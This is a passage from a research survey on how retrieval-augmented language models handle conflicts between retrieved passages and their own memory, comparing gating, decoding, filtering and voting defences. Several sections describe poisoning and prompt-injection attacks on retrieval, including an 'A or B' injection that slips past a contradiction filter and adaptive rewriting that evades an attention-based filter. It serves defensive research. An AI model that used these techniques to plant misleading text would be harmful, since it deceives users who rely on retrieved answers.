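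The method also assumes that a conflict makes the model less certain. False passages raised entropy in Bi and colleagues' measurements, but the effect was weaker in two of the four models. In Zeng and colleagues' 2024 experiments, Mistral tended to be more confident after a false passage than after a true one. If a false passage makes the model more confident, entropy falls and CK-PLUG does nothing.

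### Intent-guided decoding asks what the user wants

Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, argue that the right source depends on the request. Someone who asks what a policy document says wants the document's answer, even if the document is mistaken. Their method, intent-guided decoding, has a "strict" mode for following the context and a "truth" mode for treating it with suspicion, and the user's instruction determines which one is used.

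The method combines three predictions for each token. One comes from the user's full prompt, and another from the most relevant snippet of the retrieved text. The third comes from the model's memory and is averaged over three differently worded prompts without passages.

*p*<sub>final</sub> ∝ *p*<sub>user</sub> · (*p*<sub>context</sub> / *p*<sub>memory</sub>)<sup>*λ*</sup>

A positive *λ* favours the snippet, a negative one favours memory, and zero leaves the user's prediction unchanged. The system sets *λ* in three steps.

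1. It measures how far the snippet's prediction and memory's prediction differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Below 0.10 it does not intervene, and from 0.35 it intervenes at full strength. Halfway between, at 0.225, the strength is a quarter of the maximum.
2. It chooses a direction. The starting probability of trusting the context is 0.9 in strict mode and 0.3 in truth mode. The system multiplies the corresponding odds by the ratio of the snippet's confidence to memory's confidence, where confidence is high when entropy is low. If the resulting probability is *π*, then *λ* is proportional to 2*π* − 1.
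3. It reduces *λ* if the favoured source looks unreliable, either because the snippet gives its answer little support or because the three memory prompts produce different answers.

When the snippet's prediction and memory's are equally confident, the second step gives +0.8 in strict mode and −0.4 in truth mode. The sign changes in truth mode only if the snippet's prediction is more than 2.3 times as confident as memory's, and in strict mode only if memory's is more than nine times as confident as the snippet's.

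A separate filter handles the clearest cases before the model writes its answer. It returns the memory answer if the three memory prompts largely agree, the memory prediction makes that answer at least three times as probable per token as the snippet's answer, and the snippet's answer is not the more probable of the two under the user's full prompt.

Jin and colleagues used three question sets with supporting passages and three with misleading ones. These are the average accuracies for Qwen2.5-14B in truth mode:

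| Method | Supporting passages | Misleading passages |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 45% | 82% |
| Ordinary RAG | 86% | 30% |
| Intent-guided decoding | 81% | 74% |

The warning about misleading text was not enough by itself, since ordinary RAG received the same warning and still followed the misleading text most of the time. The gain depends heavily on a stable estimate of what the model remembers. With one memory prompt instead of three, accuracy on misleading passages fell from 74% to 55%. Removing the token-by-token correction and keeping only the filter lowered it to 53%.

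The mix of questions behind these impressive figures favours the method. Misleading passages accompany questions that the model answers well from memory, and supporting passages accompany questions that it answers badly, so confidence in memory is a good sign that the passage is false. In a collection full of recent corrections, the same confidence could be a sign that the model's memory is out of date. The starting value of 0.3 also builds in a prior suspicion of the context, which the operator sets by hand and which does not depend on the particular passage.

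### Astute RAG makes the comparison in words

All three methods so far need token probabilities. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses only prompts, so it also works with commercial models offered through an API. It first prompts the model to write a short passage from memory, or to report that it has nothing reliable to add. It then combines this passage with the retrieved ones and labels each as memory or external. The model groups the passages that agree, discards irrelevant ones, proposes an answer for each group and chooses the most reliable. In the default setup, grouping and answering take a single prompt.

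The main test used about 1,000 questions, each with ten passages from Google Search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 54.5% correctly from memory, 55.5% with ordinary RAG and 61.7% with Astute RAG. The best rival method scored 58.8%. With Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, Astute RAG beat the best rival by only 0.1 percentage points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on models that reason and follow instructions well.

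Exactly one of the direct and RAG answers was right on 19.2% of the questions put to Claude. The direct answer was right in 47.4% of these cases and the RAG answer in 52.6%, so always preferring one would fail in about half of them. Always choosing the right answer would have raised ordinary RAG's accuracy by about nine points, and Astute RAG raised it by about six. Better choices don't account for all of that gain, because Astute RAG can also combine partly correct information into a third answer. It improved accuracy even on questions where both original answers were wrong.

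When the model's first answer is wrong, it adds one more misleading passage to the comparison. In one published example, the question is who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, and Claude's own passage names Zachary Levi. One retrieved passage is grouped with it, while four others correctly name Jason Lee. Astute RAG chose Lee, but if retrieval had returned fewer correct pages, the model's mistake might have looked like independent confirmation of the wrong answer.

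Wang and colleagues report that Astute RAG picked the right answer in about 80% of conflicts, but they don't give separate results for the cases where the model's memory was wrong. If the error rate was the same whichever source was right, Astute RAG would have changed about 2% of all answers from right to wrong, compared with ordinary RAG, and about 7% from wrong to right. The gains outweigh the losses for this mixture of questions, but the margin would be smaller for a model whose memory is wrong more often.

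### Tests with persuasive false passages

Wang and colleagues' worst-case test used passages that did not contain the answer. Ordinary RAG fell more than 50 points below the model's unaided accuracy, while Astute RAG stayed close to it. False passages that do offer an answer are a harder test, and other researchers have tried both Astute RAG and CK-PLUG on them. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in a later paper also called *Parameters vs. Context*, used ConFiQA with Qwen2.5-7B. These are the exact-match scores on its single-step questions:

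| Method | Correct passages | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 31.7% | 32.3% |
| Ordinary RAG | 74.4% | 11.3% |
| CK-PLUG | 78.7% | 7.9% |
| Astute RAG | 77.6% | 10.3% |

Both methods made slightly better use of correct passages than ordinary RAG did, but resisted false ones slightly less well. The CK-PLUG result is surprising because its automatic version should lean towards memory. A different setting of *α* may explain it.

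*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) evaluated Astute RAG only on questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly without passages, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the failures. On the three parts of ConFiQA with false passages, Astute RAG kept the correct answer in 19–31% of cases, and ordinary RAG in 20–32%. Writing out the right answer beforehand did not make this small model prefer it. Both tests come from researchers promoting rival methods, and neither used a model as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they show a weakness with small models more than a flaw in the idea.

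### A simple trained gate in Mixture-of-Memories

A small amount of training can replace hand-set weights. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Memories*, store facts as question-and-answer pairs that an operator can add at any time. For each new question, the system finds the closest stored pair, and a logistic regression estimates the probability that its answer is correct. The regression uses five features:

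- how well the stored pair matches the question
- how far it leads the second-best match
- how many words the two questions share
- whether the answers of the closest pairs agree
- how probable the model finds the first token of the stored answer

Only the last feature draws on the model's own knowledge, and it works like a short version of TrustMargin's prior margin. If the estimate reaches a threshold, set between 0.35 and 0.8 depending on the model and question set, the system copies the stored answer. Otherwise the model answers without it.

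To test updates, Lu and colleagues stored the answers to 200 questions that the model had got wrong. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.5% to 100% with Llama-3.1-8B and to 99.5% with Mistral-7B. They also asked each model 200 other questions that it already answered correctly. Across these 400 queries, the gate wrongly accepted a stored fact once, changing the release year of *Call Me by Your Name* from 2017 to "May 11, 2018".

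This task is much easier than judging web pages. The store held only 200 answers, all correct, and the test questions had the same wording as the stored questions, so the gate mainly had to detect whether a stored fact belonged to the question. Lu and colleagues expect more wrong acceptances as the store grows and more entries compete for each question.

### Costs and blind spots

A system that compares answers has to search every time, whereas a gate before retrieval can save work by skipping the search. With Llama-3.1-8B, a direct answer took 0.22 seconds, ordinary RAG 1.00 and TrustMargin 4.63. Most of the extra time went on scoring, and running the scoring passes in parallel could shorten it. Intent-guided decoding needs five predictions for every token: one for the user's prompt, one for the snippet and three for memory. Astute RAG is cheaper, and Wang and colleagues put its additional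 cost at under 5%.

A gate that only chooses between two answers can help only when they differ and at least one is good. Adding TrustMargin to IRCoT, which searches repeatedly, raised the 8B model's average F1 by 6.1 points, but adding it to FLARE changed almost nothing because FLARE's answers were already close to those given without retrieval. TrustMargin also cannot abstain when both answers are wrong. Even always choosing the better answer would have reached only 50.2 F1 with the 8B model.

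The model's confidence is also an unreliable way to choose between answers. *LODESTAR* (2026) tested using semantic entropy, which measures whether repeated answers agree in meaning, to choose among ten candidate answers, one for each retrieved passage. Several candidates often had the same score. With ties broken at random, this method had an F1 of 0.477, the same as always taking the answer from the top-ranked passage.

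TrustMargin fails worst when the model is confident in a wrong memory. Suppose a model that learned *Chevron* as current law is given a passage about the 2024 ruling, and the prior margin for the new answer is −5. The binding margin would have to exceed 7 for the gate to accept the correction. The same rule protects the model when a false passage contradicts something it knows well, because the gate measures only how strongly the model's memory conflicts with the passage.

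## The view that passages should be judged by source and agreement, not by the model's beliefs

Comparing a retrieved answer with the model's own answer helps only if the model's own answer is reliable, and on recent events it often isn't. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a news question set. The model answered 2% correctly from memory and 61% with ten Google results. The researchers therefore treat the model's prior knowledge as unavailable or unreliable, and argue that there would otherwise be no need to retrieve anything.

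Researchers who take this view base the decision to use retrieved text on the passages themselves. Some check whether a passage is relevant and contains an answer. Others look for signs that one passage influences the model far more than the rest. A more cautious approach limits how much any one passage can change the answer, without trying to identify the bad ones.

### Checking for relevance and sufficiency

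Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, placed a small classifier between the retriever and the model. (The method is often called CRAG, but it is unrelated to the CRAG benchmark.) The classifier, a fine-tuned T5 model with 0.77 billion parameters, reads the question with each passage and gives the pair a relevance score between −1 and 1. The system then takes one of three actions:

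- **Correct:** At least one passage scores above an upper threshold, 0.59 on PopQA. The system splits the passages into short strips, drops the irrelevant ones and gives the rest to the model.
- **Incorrect:** Every passage scores below a lower threshold, −0.99 on PopQA. The system discards them all and searches the web, preferring authoritative sites such as Wikipedia.
- **Ambiguous:** The scores fall in between, and the system uses both sources.

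The names are misleading because the classifier doesn't check whether a passage is true. Its positive training examples came from the Wikipedia article on the question's subject, and its negative examples were other search results. A passage that falsely names Sacramento as the capital of Harding County would look much like a positive example.

*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) rebuilt the system with open components. The rebuilt system answered 54.4% of 1,385 PopQA questions about obscure subjects correctly, compared with 51.4% for plain RAG. The gain may not come from the gate, since plain RAG read only the top passage. Adding a Wikipedia search, which replaced the original web search, lowered the score to 53.2%. In nine examples that Yalavarthi examined word by word, the classifier's score depended mostly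 on whether the names in the question also appeared in the passage. On science questions, which seldom name a person, the classifier rated 88.3% of cases ambiguous.

Attackers write their passages to be relevant, so a relevance filter may even help them. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) found in *Through the Stealth Lens* that rerankers, which reorder search results by relevance, consistently score poisoned passages highly because they contain a clear answer to the question. The researchers then deleted the passage that the reranker scored as most relevant. Against prompt injection, in which the planted text instructs the model to give a certain answer, this reduced the attack success rate from 88.2% to 4% for Llama 2 on RealtimeQA. But such a filter is hardly practical, because it would also delete the top-ranked passage when none of the passages are poisoned.

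*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test than relevance. Retrieved text is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human labels of sufficiency in 93% of 115 cases.

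The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so that a system can apply it without knowing the truth. The Harding County passage is therefore sufficient on its own. If another passage names California and nothing resolves the conflict, the text as a whole becomes insufficient. The test can detect unresolved conflicts between passages, but not a false claim that no other passage contradicts.

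Rejecting all insufficient text would also lose correct answers. The leading models of 2024 answered 35–62% of questions correctly with insufficient text, sometimes because it filled a gap in what the model already knew. Joren and colleagues instead combine the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence in a logistic regression, and the system abstains when the combined score is too low. Among the questions it did answer, the share of correct answers rose by up to 2–10%, depending on the model. This method again relies on the model's beliefs, and with Gemma 27B on MuSiQue the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight.

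### Traces of planted text in the model's attention

If one planted passage overrides nine good ones, it must have an unusually large influence on the answer. Choudhary and colleagues try to detect that influence in the model's attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes the next one. Their Attention-Variance Filter, or AV Filter, works as follows:

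1. The model answers the question with all the passages in the prompt.
2. The system averages the attention weights over all layers and adds up the attention that the answer's tokens give to each passage. It can count every token in the passage or only the five or ten that receive the most.
3. It converts the totals into percentages and computes their variance.
4. If the variance exceeds a threshold of 26.2, it removes the passage with the highest share and repeats the check. It stops once it has removed as many passages as the operator expects an attacker to control.

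If ten passages have equal influence, each has a share of 10% and the variance is 0. If one passage has 28% and the others have 8% each, the variance is 36, and the filter removes that passage. A single outlier reaches the threshold at a share of about 25%. The researchers estimated the threshold from clean RealtimeQA results with Llama 2, then used it unchanged on the other models and datasets.

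The table shows accuracy on RealtimeQA when the filter counts every token. One of the ten passages in the attack is a prompt injection.

| Model | Clean, no filter | Clean, filter | Attack, no filter | Attack, filter | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 72.0% | 64.0% | 52.2% | 65.0% | 26.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 2 | 61.0% | 56.0% | 5.8% | 60.2% | 88.2% | 5.0% |
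| Llama 3.1 | 71.0% | 67.0% | 48.4% | 68.2% | 14.0% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 63.0% | 52.4% | 61.2% | 33.4% | 7.0% |

With three of the four models, the filtered system was slightly more accurate under attack than on clean data. The filter tends to remove something, and when no passage is bad, it can only remove a good one. It removed a good passage in 24% of clean cases on average, which Choudhary and colleagues call its false-positive rate. Since the filter could remove at most one passage in ten, this is about 2.4% of the good passages. GPT-4o's attention weights are not public, so the researchers used Mistral-7B's instead.

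Choudhary and colleagues also attacked their own filter. A search program repeatedly rewrote the poisoned passage to find wording that made the model give the wrong answer while keeping the variance of attention low. The attack succeeded on 22% of questions on average and on 35% at most (seven of 20). Each setting had only 20 questions, and the researchers favoured those on which the original attack had already worked. The search needed the model's weights and the exact passages beside the planted one, and it took up to five hours per question on average. They therefore regard the result as an extreme limit, not a practical threat. Other filters that look for traces of planted text include RAGuard and TrustRAG.

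### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, the system that Xiang and colleagues built, doesn't need to recognise a poisoned passage. It follows a strategy they call isolate-then-aggregate:

1. The system divides the retrieved passages into groups, by default with one passage in each.
2. The model answers the question once per group without seeing the other groups, and it may answer "I don't know".
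3. The system combines the answers with a rule that limits how much each one counts.

A planted passage can then corrupt only the answer from its own group, whereas in ordinary RAG a planted instruction can affect how the model uses everything else in the prompt.

Majority voting is the simplest rule for the last step. Suppose that seven of ten passages lead to "California" and three to "Harding County". A retriever returns a fixed number of passages, so each one an attacker plants pushes out the passage at the bottom of the list. The outcome therefore depends on which answer the lost passages supported. If all ten original passages stayed, four planted passages would produce a tie and five would reverse the result.

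| Planted passages | Lost passages supported California | Lost passages supported Harding County first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7–3 | 7–3 |
| 1 | 6–4 | 7–3 |
| 2 | 5–5 | 7–3 |
| 3 | 4–6 | 7–3 |
| 4 | 3–7 | 6–4 |
| 5 | 2–8 | 5–5 |

One planted passage can't change the result in either column. If the lowest-ranked passages supported California, two can force a tie and three can reverse the vote.

Xiang and colleagues turn this reasoning into a certificate. To check a question against *k*′ planted passages, they drop the bottom *k*′ passages, count the votes of the rest, and require the winner to lead by more than *k*′. In the less favourable column, dropping two passages leaves a vote of five to three, so the check fails because the lead is only two. When the check succeeds, the result holds for any text an attacker could write, even with full knowledge of the system, but not for more than *k*′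 planted passages. The certificate guarantees only that the outcome of the vote stays the same, so if seven honest pages repeat a mistake, it guarantees the wrong answer. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the questions on which the system must give the correct answer whatever the attacker does.

Voting works for multiple-choice questions but not for free text, where "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. For short answers, RobustRAG extracts keywords from the answer produced from each passage, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model answer from these keywords alone. With the default settings and ten passages, a keyword must appear in at least two answers if six to ten of the passages produced an answer. If five or fewer did, one appearance is enough, so a single planted passage can get its keyword accepted.

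Another version adds up the next-token probabilities from the separate passages, so no passage can contribute more than 1 to any token's total. For longer texts, the system requires the top token to have a clear lead and otherwise uses the token the model would have chosen without retrieval. Even this version therefore uses the model's memory, as a fallback that planted text can't affect.

With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, the keyword version answered 71% of questions correctly on clean data and 72% when one of ten passages was a prompt injection. Its certified accuracy against one planted passage was only 38%, because certification covers the worst possible text and the researchers count a question as uncertified when it has too many possible outcomes to check. On multiple-choice questions, where voting works directly, certified accuracy was 69–71%. When the attacker controlled five of the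 ten passages, the keyword version's certified accuracy fell to zero. Answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as with plain RAG.

Xiang and colleagues found little loss of accuracy on clean question-answering data, but researchers with rival methods later found larger losses. On RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) measured 56% accuracy for the keyword version and 64% for plain RAG in *ReliabilityRAG*, while Choudhary and colleagues measured 56% and 72%. Scoring may explain part of the difference, since Xiang and colleagues accept any output that contains the correct answer, while Choudhary and colleagues also require it to leave out the attacker's answer.

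Isolating passages should also reduce accuracy on multi-hop questions, because no single passage contains the whole answer. Choudhary and colleagues report that on HotpotQA the separate answers were always "I don't know". Yet the keyword version beat plain RAG on clean data with two of three models, so their accuracy figures do not show the expected loss. The weakness appeared under attack, when planted passages that stated a complete wrong answer succeeded 16–25% of the time. Such a passage has little competition when each genuine passage holds only a fragment of the right answer.

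### Contradiction graphs and source rank

Shen and colleagues object that RobustRAG loses too much information by reducing passages to keywords. Their system, ReliabilityRAG, also answers from each passage separately, but it uses those answers only to decide which passages to keep.

The system first drops any passage from which the language model answers "I don't know". A natural language inference model, trained to classify whether one statement contradicts another, then compares every pair of remaining answers. The system builds a graph with one point for each passage and a line between any two whose answers contradict each other. It finds the largest set of points with no lines between them, known as a maximum independent set, and gives those passages to the language model in full. With 20 passages there are about a million possible sets, which a computer can check in milliseconds.

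Suppose passages 1, 3 and 4 lead to the answer "California", and passages 2 and 5 lead to "Harding County". A line connects every two passages that disagree, so the largest set with no lines between its passages is 1, 3 and 4. Source rank decides between equally large sets. If passages 1 and 4 disagree with 2 and 3, the system keeps 1 and 4 because they include the top-ranked passage.

This method keeps exactly the honest passages if the contradiction model is perfect, the honest passages all agree, and they are in the majority. Shen and colleagues also prove a weaker result for an imperfect model, provided the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages. That proof assumes that the model's errors are independent across pairs of passages. An attacker can break this assumption, because wording that hides one contradiction will probably hide the others.

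The researchers tested one such attack, in which the planted passage instructs the model to answer "A or B", where A is correct and B is the attacker's answer. The contradiction model rarely flags "A or B" as contradicting "A". When the planted passage held the top position, it survived the filter on 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for an ordinary prompt injection. But accuracy did not fall, because the model usually chose A after reading "A or B" beside passages that supported A. The researchers acknowledge that other attacks might do better.

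The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions with ten passages, one of which is a prompt injection in the attack columns.

| Model | Method | Clean | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Plain RAG | 56.2% | 40.0% | 13.6% |
| | RobustRAG | 46.4% | 44.4% | 44.0% |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 60.0% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Plain RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
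| | RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG barely reduces clean accuracy here, and it avoids most of the damage RobustRAG does to longer texts such as biographies. It raised the typical time per question with Mistral-7B from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

For longer lists, the system relies more on rank. It draws 20 random pairs from 50 passages, answers from each pair, and builds the graph from those answers. Each passage is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it. Before the system drops irrelevant passages, the top one appears about four times on average in the 40 draws, while the last has about a 2% chance of appearing at all. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, a prompt injection succeeded about 22% of the time at rank 1 and 1% at rank 50. The rank 1 result was worse than RobustRAG's.

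### Rank as evidence of reliability

Using rank this way works only if provenance, meaning where a passage came from, is hard to fake. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have been made more resistant to manipulation over more than two decades, so it is much harder for an attacker to reach the top result than the fiftieth. Citation counts or scores such as PageRank, which rates a page by the links to it, could serve the same purpose in other collections. Xiang and colleagues disagree and exclude both rank and timestamps from their defence because attackers can manipulate them.

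The experiments don't settle this. The search snippets were often cut off, so Shen and colleagues reordered them with a reranker before testing. The "reliable" passages were therefore the ones the reranker scored as most relevant, and poisoned passages tend to get high relevance scores. The researchers also chose the planted passage's rank instead of letting the reranker place it. In a system that ranks passages with a reranker, planted text could well end up near the top, where ReliabilityRAG is weakest.

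Even an accurate record of the source doesn't guarantee that a passage is reliable. Choudhary and colleagues list editing Wikipedia as one way to plant text, and Wikipedia is one of the sites that Corrective RAG prefers. An attacker who takes over a respected page gains its rank, as does one whose forged page passes for the original.

### When agreement is misleading

All the methods that rely on agreement assume that good passages outnumber bad ones. The attackers in *PoisonedRAG* could plant several texts per question, but tests of defences usually include fewer. For example, *PRA-RAG* (2026), which aggregates the vector representations of small sets of passages, uses one poisoned text among eight in its default test.

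The number of good passages that contain the answer is also often small. In the search results that Shen and colleagues used, only 19% to 31% of passages contained the correct answer word for word. If only one passage does, three planted passages can outvote it. The AV Filter's designers also acknowledge that a lone correct passage may attract most of the model's attention because it is the only one with the answer, and the filter may then remove it. The first report of the *Loper Bright* decision would have been such a passage among nine older pages that described *Chevron* as current law.

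Copying makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose nine sources each have a 30% chance of making the same error. If they err independently, a majority will be wrong about 10% of the time. If eight of them copied the ninth, the majority will be wrong 30% of the time, and the vote will always be unanimous. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG count passages without checking whether they share an origin. To study attacks on several passages at once in one of ReliabilityRAG's own tests, Shen and colleagues replaced irrelevant passages with rephrased copies of relevant ones. With four of ten passages under attack, ReliabilityRAG scored about 52% on RealtimeQA and RobustRAG about 26%, but much of the unattacked majority repeated the same few sources in different words, which an attacker could do just as easily.

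A model's memory could sometimes correct such a false consensus, and ignoring it can lower accuracy on questions the model knows well. Shen and colleagues compared their system with Astute RAG, which includes a passage the model writes from memory. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when the top-ranked of ten passages makes a false claim.

| Method | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
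|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 45.0% | 58.6% | 43.4% |
| Astute RAG | 39.0% | 57.0% | 66.4% |
| RobustRAG | 67.0% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70.0% | 64.2% | 60.4% |

Astute RAG did worst on the news questions and best on general trivia. Its lead on trivia disappeared when the false passage was at rank 10. With the two smaller models, ReliabilityRAG was ahead on trivia at both ranks.

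## Can a gate tell a false passage from a correct update?

Methods that count votes, such as the certified voting in RobustRAG, can't help when only one passage answers the question. The gate then has a relevant, fluent passage that contradicts the model's memory, which could be a falsehood or a correct update. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, made false passages by swapping names. For a question about who is president of India, the original passage reports that Ram Nath Kovind took office on 25 July 2017, and the false version replaces his name with Jaime Jarrín. But Kovind left office in 2022, so an up-to-date page would name Droupadi Murmu, and it would contradict a model that remembers Kovind just as the false passage does.

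*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) mentions a case that should be easier. In May 2024, Google's search engine recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, based on a forum user's joke. A model can safely reject that advice from memory, since glue will never become an ingredient. Memory is weaker evidence about office holders, prices and legal rules, which change.

### Counting the errors

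Suppose a gate handles 100 conflicts between a retrieved passage and the model's memory. In 70 of them the passage is a correct update, in the other 30 it is false, and every signal the gate uses has the same value in all 100. Always accepting the passage produces 30 errors, and always rejecting it produces 70. Changing the gate's threshold can't separate the true passages from the false ones, because they all get the same score. If 70 of the passages were false instead, always accepting would produce 70 errors and always rejecting would produce 30.

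| Rule | 70 updates, 30 falsehoods | 30 updates, 70 falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 30 errors | 70 errors |
| Always reject | 70 errors | 30 errors |
| Accept half at random | 50 errors | 50 errors |
| Reject only what a source check flags | 19 errors | 31 errors |

The last row adds outside information. Suppose a check on where passages come from flags 60% of the falsehoods and 10% of the updates. In the first mixture, the gate misses 12 falsehoods and rejects 7 updates, so it makes 19 errors instead of 30. In the second, it misses 28 falsehoods and rejects 3 updates, so it makes 31 errors, one more than if it had rejected everything.

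A gate in this position therefore needs either outside information about the passage or an assumption about how often such passages are false. If the outside information is weak, the gate needs both, because the same check helps with only one of the two collections.

Pham Van and Tran express this with Bayes' rule:

log [*P*(passage right) / *P*(memory right)] = log (*ρ*<sub>c</sub> / *ρ*<sub>m</sub>) + log [*P*(*E* | passage right) / *P*(*E* | memory right)]

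Here *ρ*<sub>c</sub> is the share of conflicts in which the passage is right, *ρ*<sub>m</sub> is the share in which the memory is right, and *E* is all the information available to the gate. In the first mixture, *ρ*<sub>c</sub> is 0.7 and *ρ*<sub>m</sub> is 0.3. If *E* is equally likely whether the passage or the memory is right, the last term is zero, and the passage has a 70% chance of being right no matter how the gate processes *E*.

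Some common signals can detect a conflict between the passage and the model's own prediction but don't show which is right. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, for example, measures how much the model's predictions with and without the passage differ, and swapping the two predictions doesn't change its value. Jin and colleagues use it only to set the strength of their intervention, not its direction.

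Pham Van and Tran tested the argument on AdaCAD, a decoding method that amplifies the passage's influence more as the divergence grows. Their benchmark, GRACE, takes facts from Wikidata and can pair the same question with correct or altered facts. When the facts were false, AdaCAD's average weight with Llama-3.1-8B was 0.375 if the model could answer correctly from memory and 0.367 if it could not. On the questions the model could answer from memory, AdaCAD was wrong 69.7% of the time with false facts, compared with 19.9% for a plain prompt that let the model use both its memory and the supplied facts. With correct facts, AdaCAD scored highest of any method. These results support the argument only indirectly, because both weights come from false facts. A direct test would compare the weights for false passages that contradict a correct memory with those for true passages that contradict a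 wrong one.

The model's confidence in its own answer often does indicate whether a passage that contradicts it is right. A model tends to be less sure of its guess when it never learned the fact, so a passage that contradicts an unsure guess is probably right. But when a fact changes, the model stays as sure of the old fact as it was before, so its confidence no longer provides this clue. TrustMargin can therefore reject the report of the 2024 ruling.

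### A theory of gating with nearest neighbours

Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, derive the optimal gate for a simplified system. Each question is a point *x*, and the outside collection is a set of stored points, each with a label that stands for an answer. The retriever finds the *k* stored points nearest to the question, and its prediction *r*(*y*) is the share of those neighbours with label *y*. A gate *λ* between 0 and 1 mixes *r*(*y*) with the language model's prediction, *p*<sub>LM</sub>(*y*), in the same weighted sum that the kNN-LM uses.

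The theory also has a trust weight, which depends on the distances *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>k</sub> between the question and its neighbours:

*w* = (1/*k*) · Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(−*d*<sub>j</sub>²)

The weight is close to 1 when the neighbours are near the question and falls towards 0 as they get farther away.

To find the best hard gate, Biau and Boyer compare the expected losses of the two sources. With *p*\*(*y*) as the true probability of each answer, the losses are

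*ℓ*<sub>LM</sub> = −Σ<sub>y</sub> *p*\*(*y*) log *p*<sub>LM</sub>(*y*) and *ℓ*<sub>r</sub> = −Σ<sub>y</sub> *p*\*(*y*) log *r*(*y*)

The gate should use the retrieved labels only if

*ℓ*<sub>r</sub> + *ζ*(1 − *w*) < *ℓ*<sub>LM</sub>

The constant *ζ* sets the penalty for relying on distant neighbours.

Suppose the question is whether US courts must defer to a federal agency's reading of an unclear law. The model gives "no" a probability of 0.2 and "yes" 0.8. Nine of ten neighbours are labelled "no" and one is labelled "yes". All ten are at a distance of 0.5, so *w* is 0.78, and with *ζ* = 2 the penalty is 0.44.

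| | True answer is "no" | True answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from the model's answer | −log 0.2 = 1.61 | −log 0.8 = 0.22 |
| Loss from the retrieved labels, plus penalty | −log 0.9 + 0.44 = 0.55 | −log 0.1 + 0.44 = 2.74 |
| Best decision | Accept | Reject |

In the first column, the nine labels are a correct update, while in the second, someone has invented the ruling. Both columns have the same distances, labels and model probabilities. The best gate reaches opposite decisions only because its formula includes *p*\*, the true probabilities of the answers. A deployed system doesn't have those probabilities, and it wouldn't need a gate if it did.

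The trust weight can't distinguish a false passage from a correct update, because its formula contains only distances. If the ten neighbours were at a distance of 1.5, *w* would be 0.11 and the penalty 1.79, and the gate would reject even the correct update. Rejecting distant text is a sensible protection against passages on other subjects, but a false passage about agency deference is as close to the question as a true one.

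### What corrupted labels do to the trust weight

Biau and Boyer also consider a collection with false labels. Near a stored point, a share *ρ* of the labels comes from an arbitrary wrong distribution *s*, and the rest comes from the true one:

*q*(*y*) = (1 − *ρ*) · *p*\*(*y*) + *ρ* · *s*(*y*)

They prove that as the collection grows, *w* approaches exp(−*D*²), where *D* is the distance from the question to the nearest region that the collection covers. For a question inside a covered region, *w* approaches 1 whatever the value of *ρ*. The retriever's prediction also approaches the corrupted distribution *q*. If 30% of the labels near a question are wrong, a larger collection reproduces that error rate more exactly, and the penalty for using the collection disappears.

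Biau and Boyer state in the paper's appendix that corruption leaves the trust weight unchanged. Later in the same appendix, they seem to contradict this by writing that *w* shrinks and the gate shifts towards the language model when the question moves away from the collection "or corruption increases". Their proof supports this for distance but not for corruption. The best gate does respond to corruption, but only through *ℓ*<sub>r</sub>, which again requires the true probabilities.

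The theory's measure of hallucination has the same limit. It multiplies *w* by 1 − *p*<sub>LM</sub>(*y*<sub>r</sub>), where *y*<sub>r</sub> is the most common retrieved label. In the example, this gives 0.78 × 0.8 = 0.62 in both columns. Biau and Boyer interpret a high value as a risk of hallucination because they define hallucination as output that the retrieved evidence doesn't support, which includes a correct answer that contradicts nine false labels.

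They tested the gate on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, with a simple classifier in place of the language model. The gated system identified 95.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 94.4% for the neighbours alone and 93.3% for the classifier alone. When they added noise to the test images, the trust weight fell, as the theory predicts, and the gated system was still the most accurate. They had randomized 30% of the labels in the classifier's training data but kept the stored labels correct, which resembles a language model with unreliable knowledge and a reliable collection. They did not test correct training labels with corrupted stored labels, which is the case that matters for false passages.

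### Missing and misleading evidence in GRAB-RAG

If a model can't tell whether a passage is true, it might at least decline to answer. Setiawan built a benchmark called GRAB-RAG to test this. It gives the same question with five passages under four conditions:

- **Supportive:** All five passages come from those that the dataset marks as supporting the correct answer, with repeats to fill the slots.
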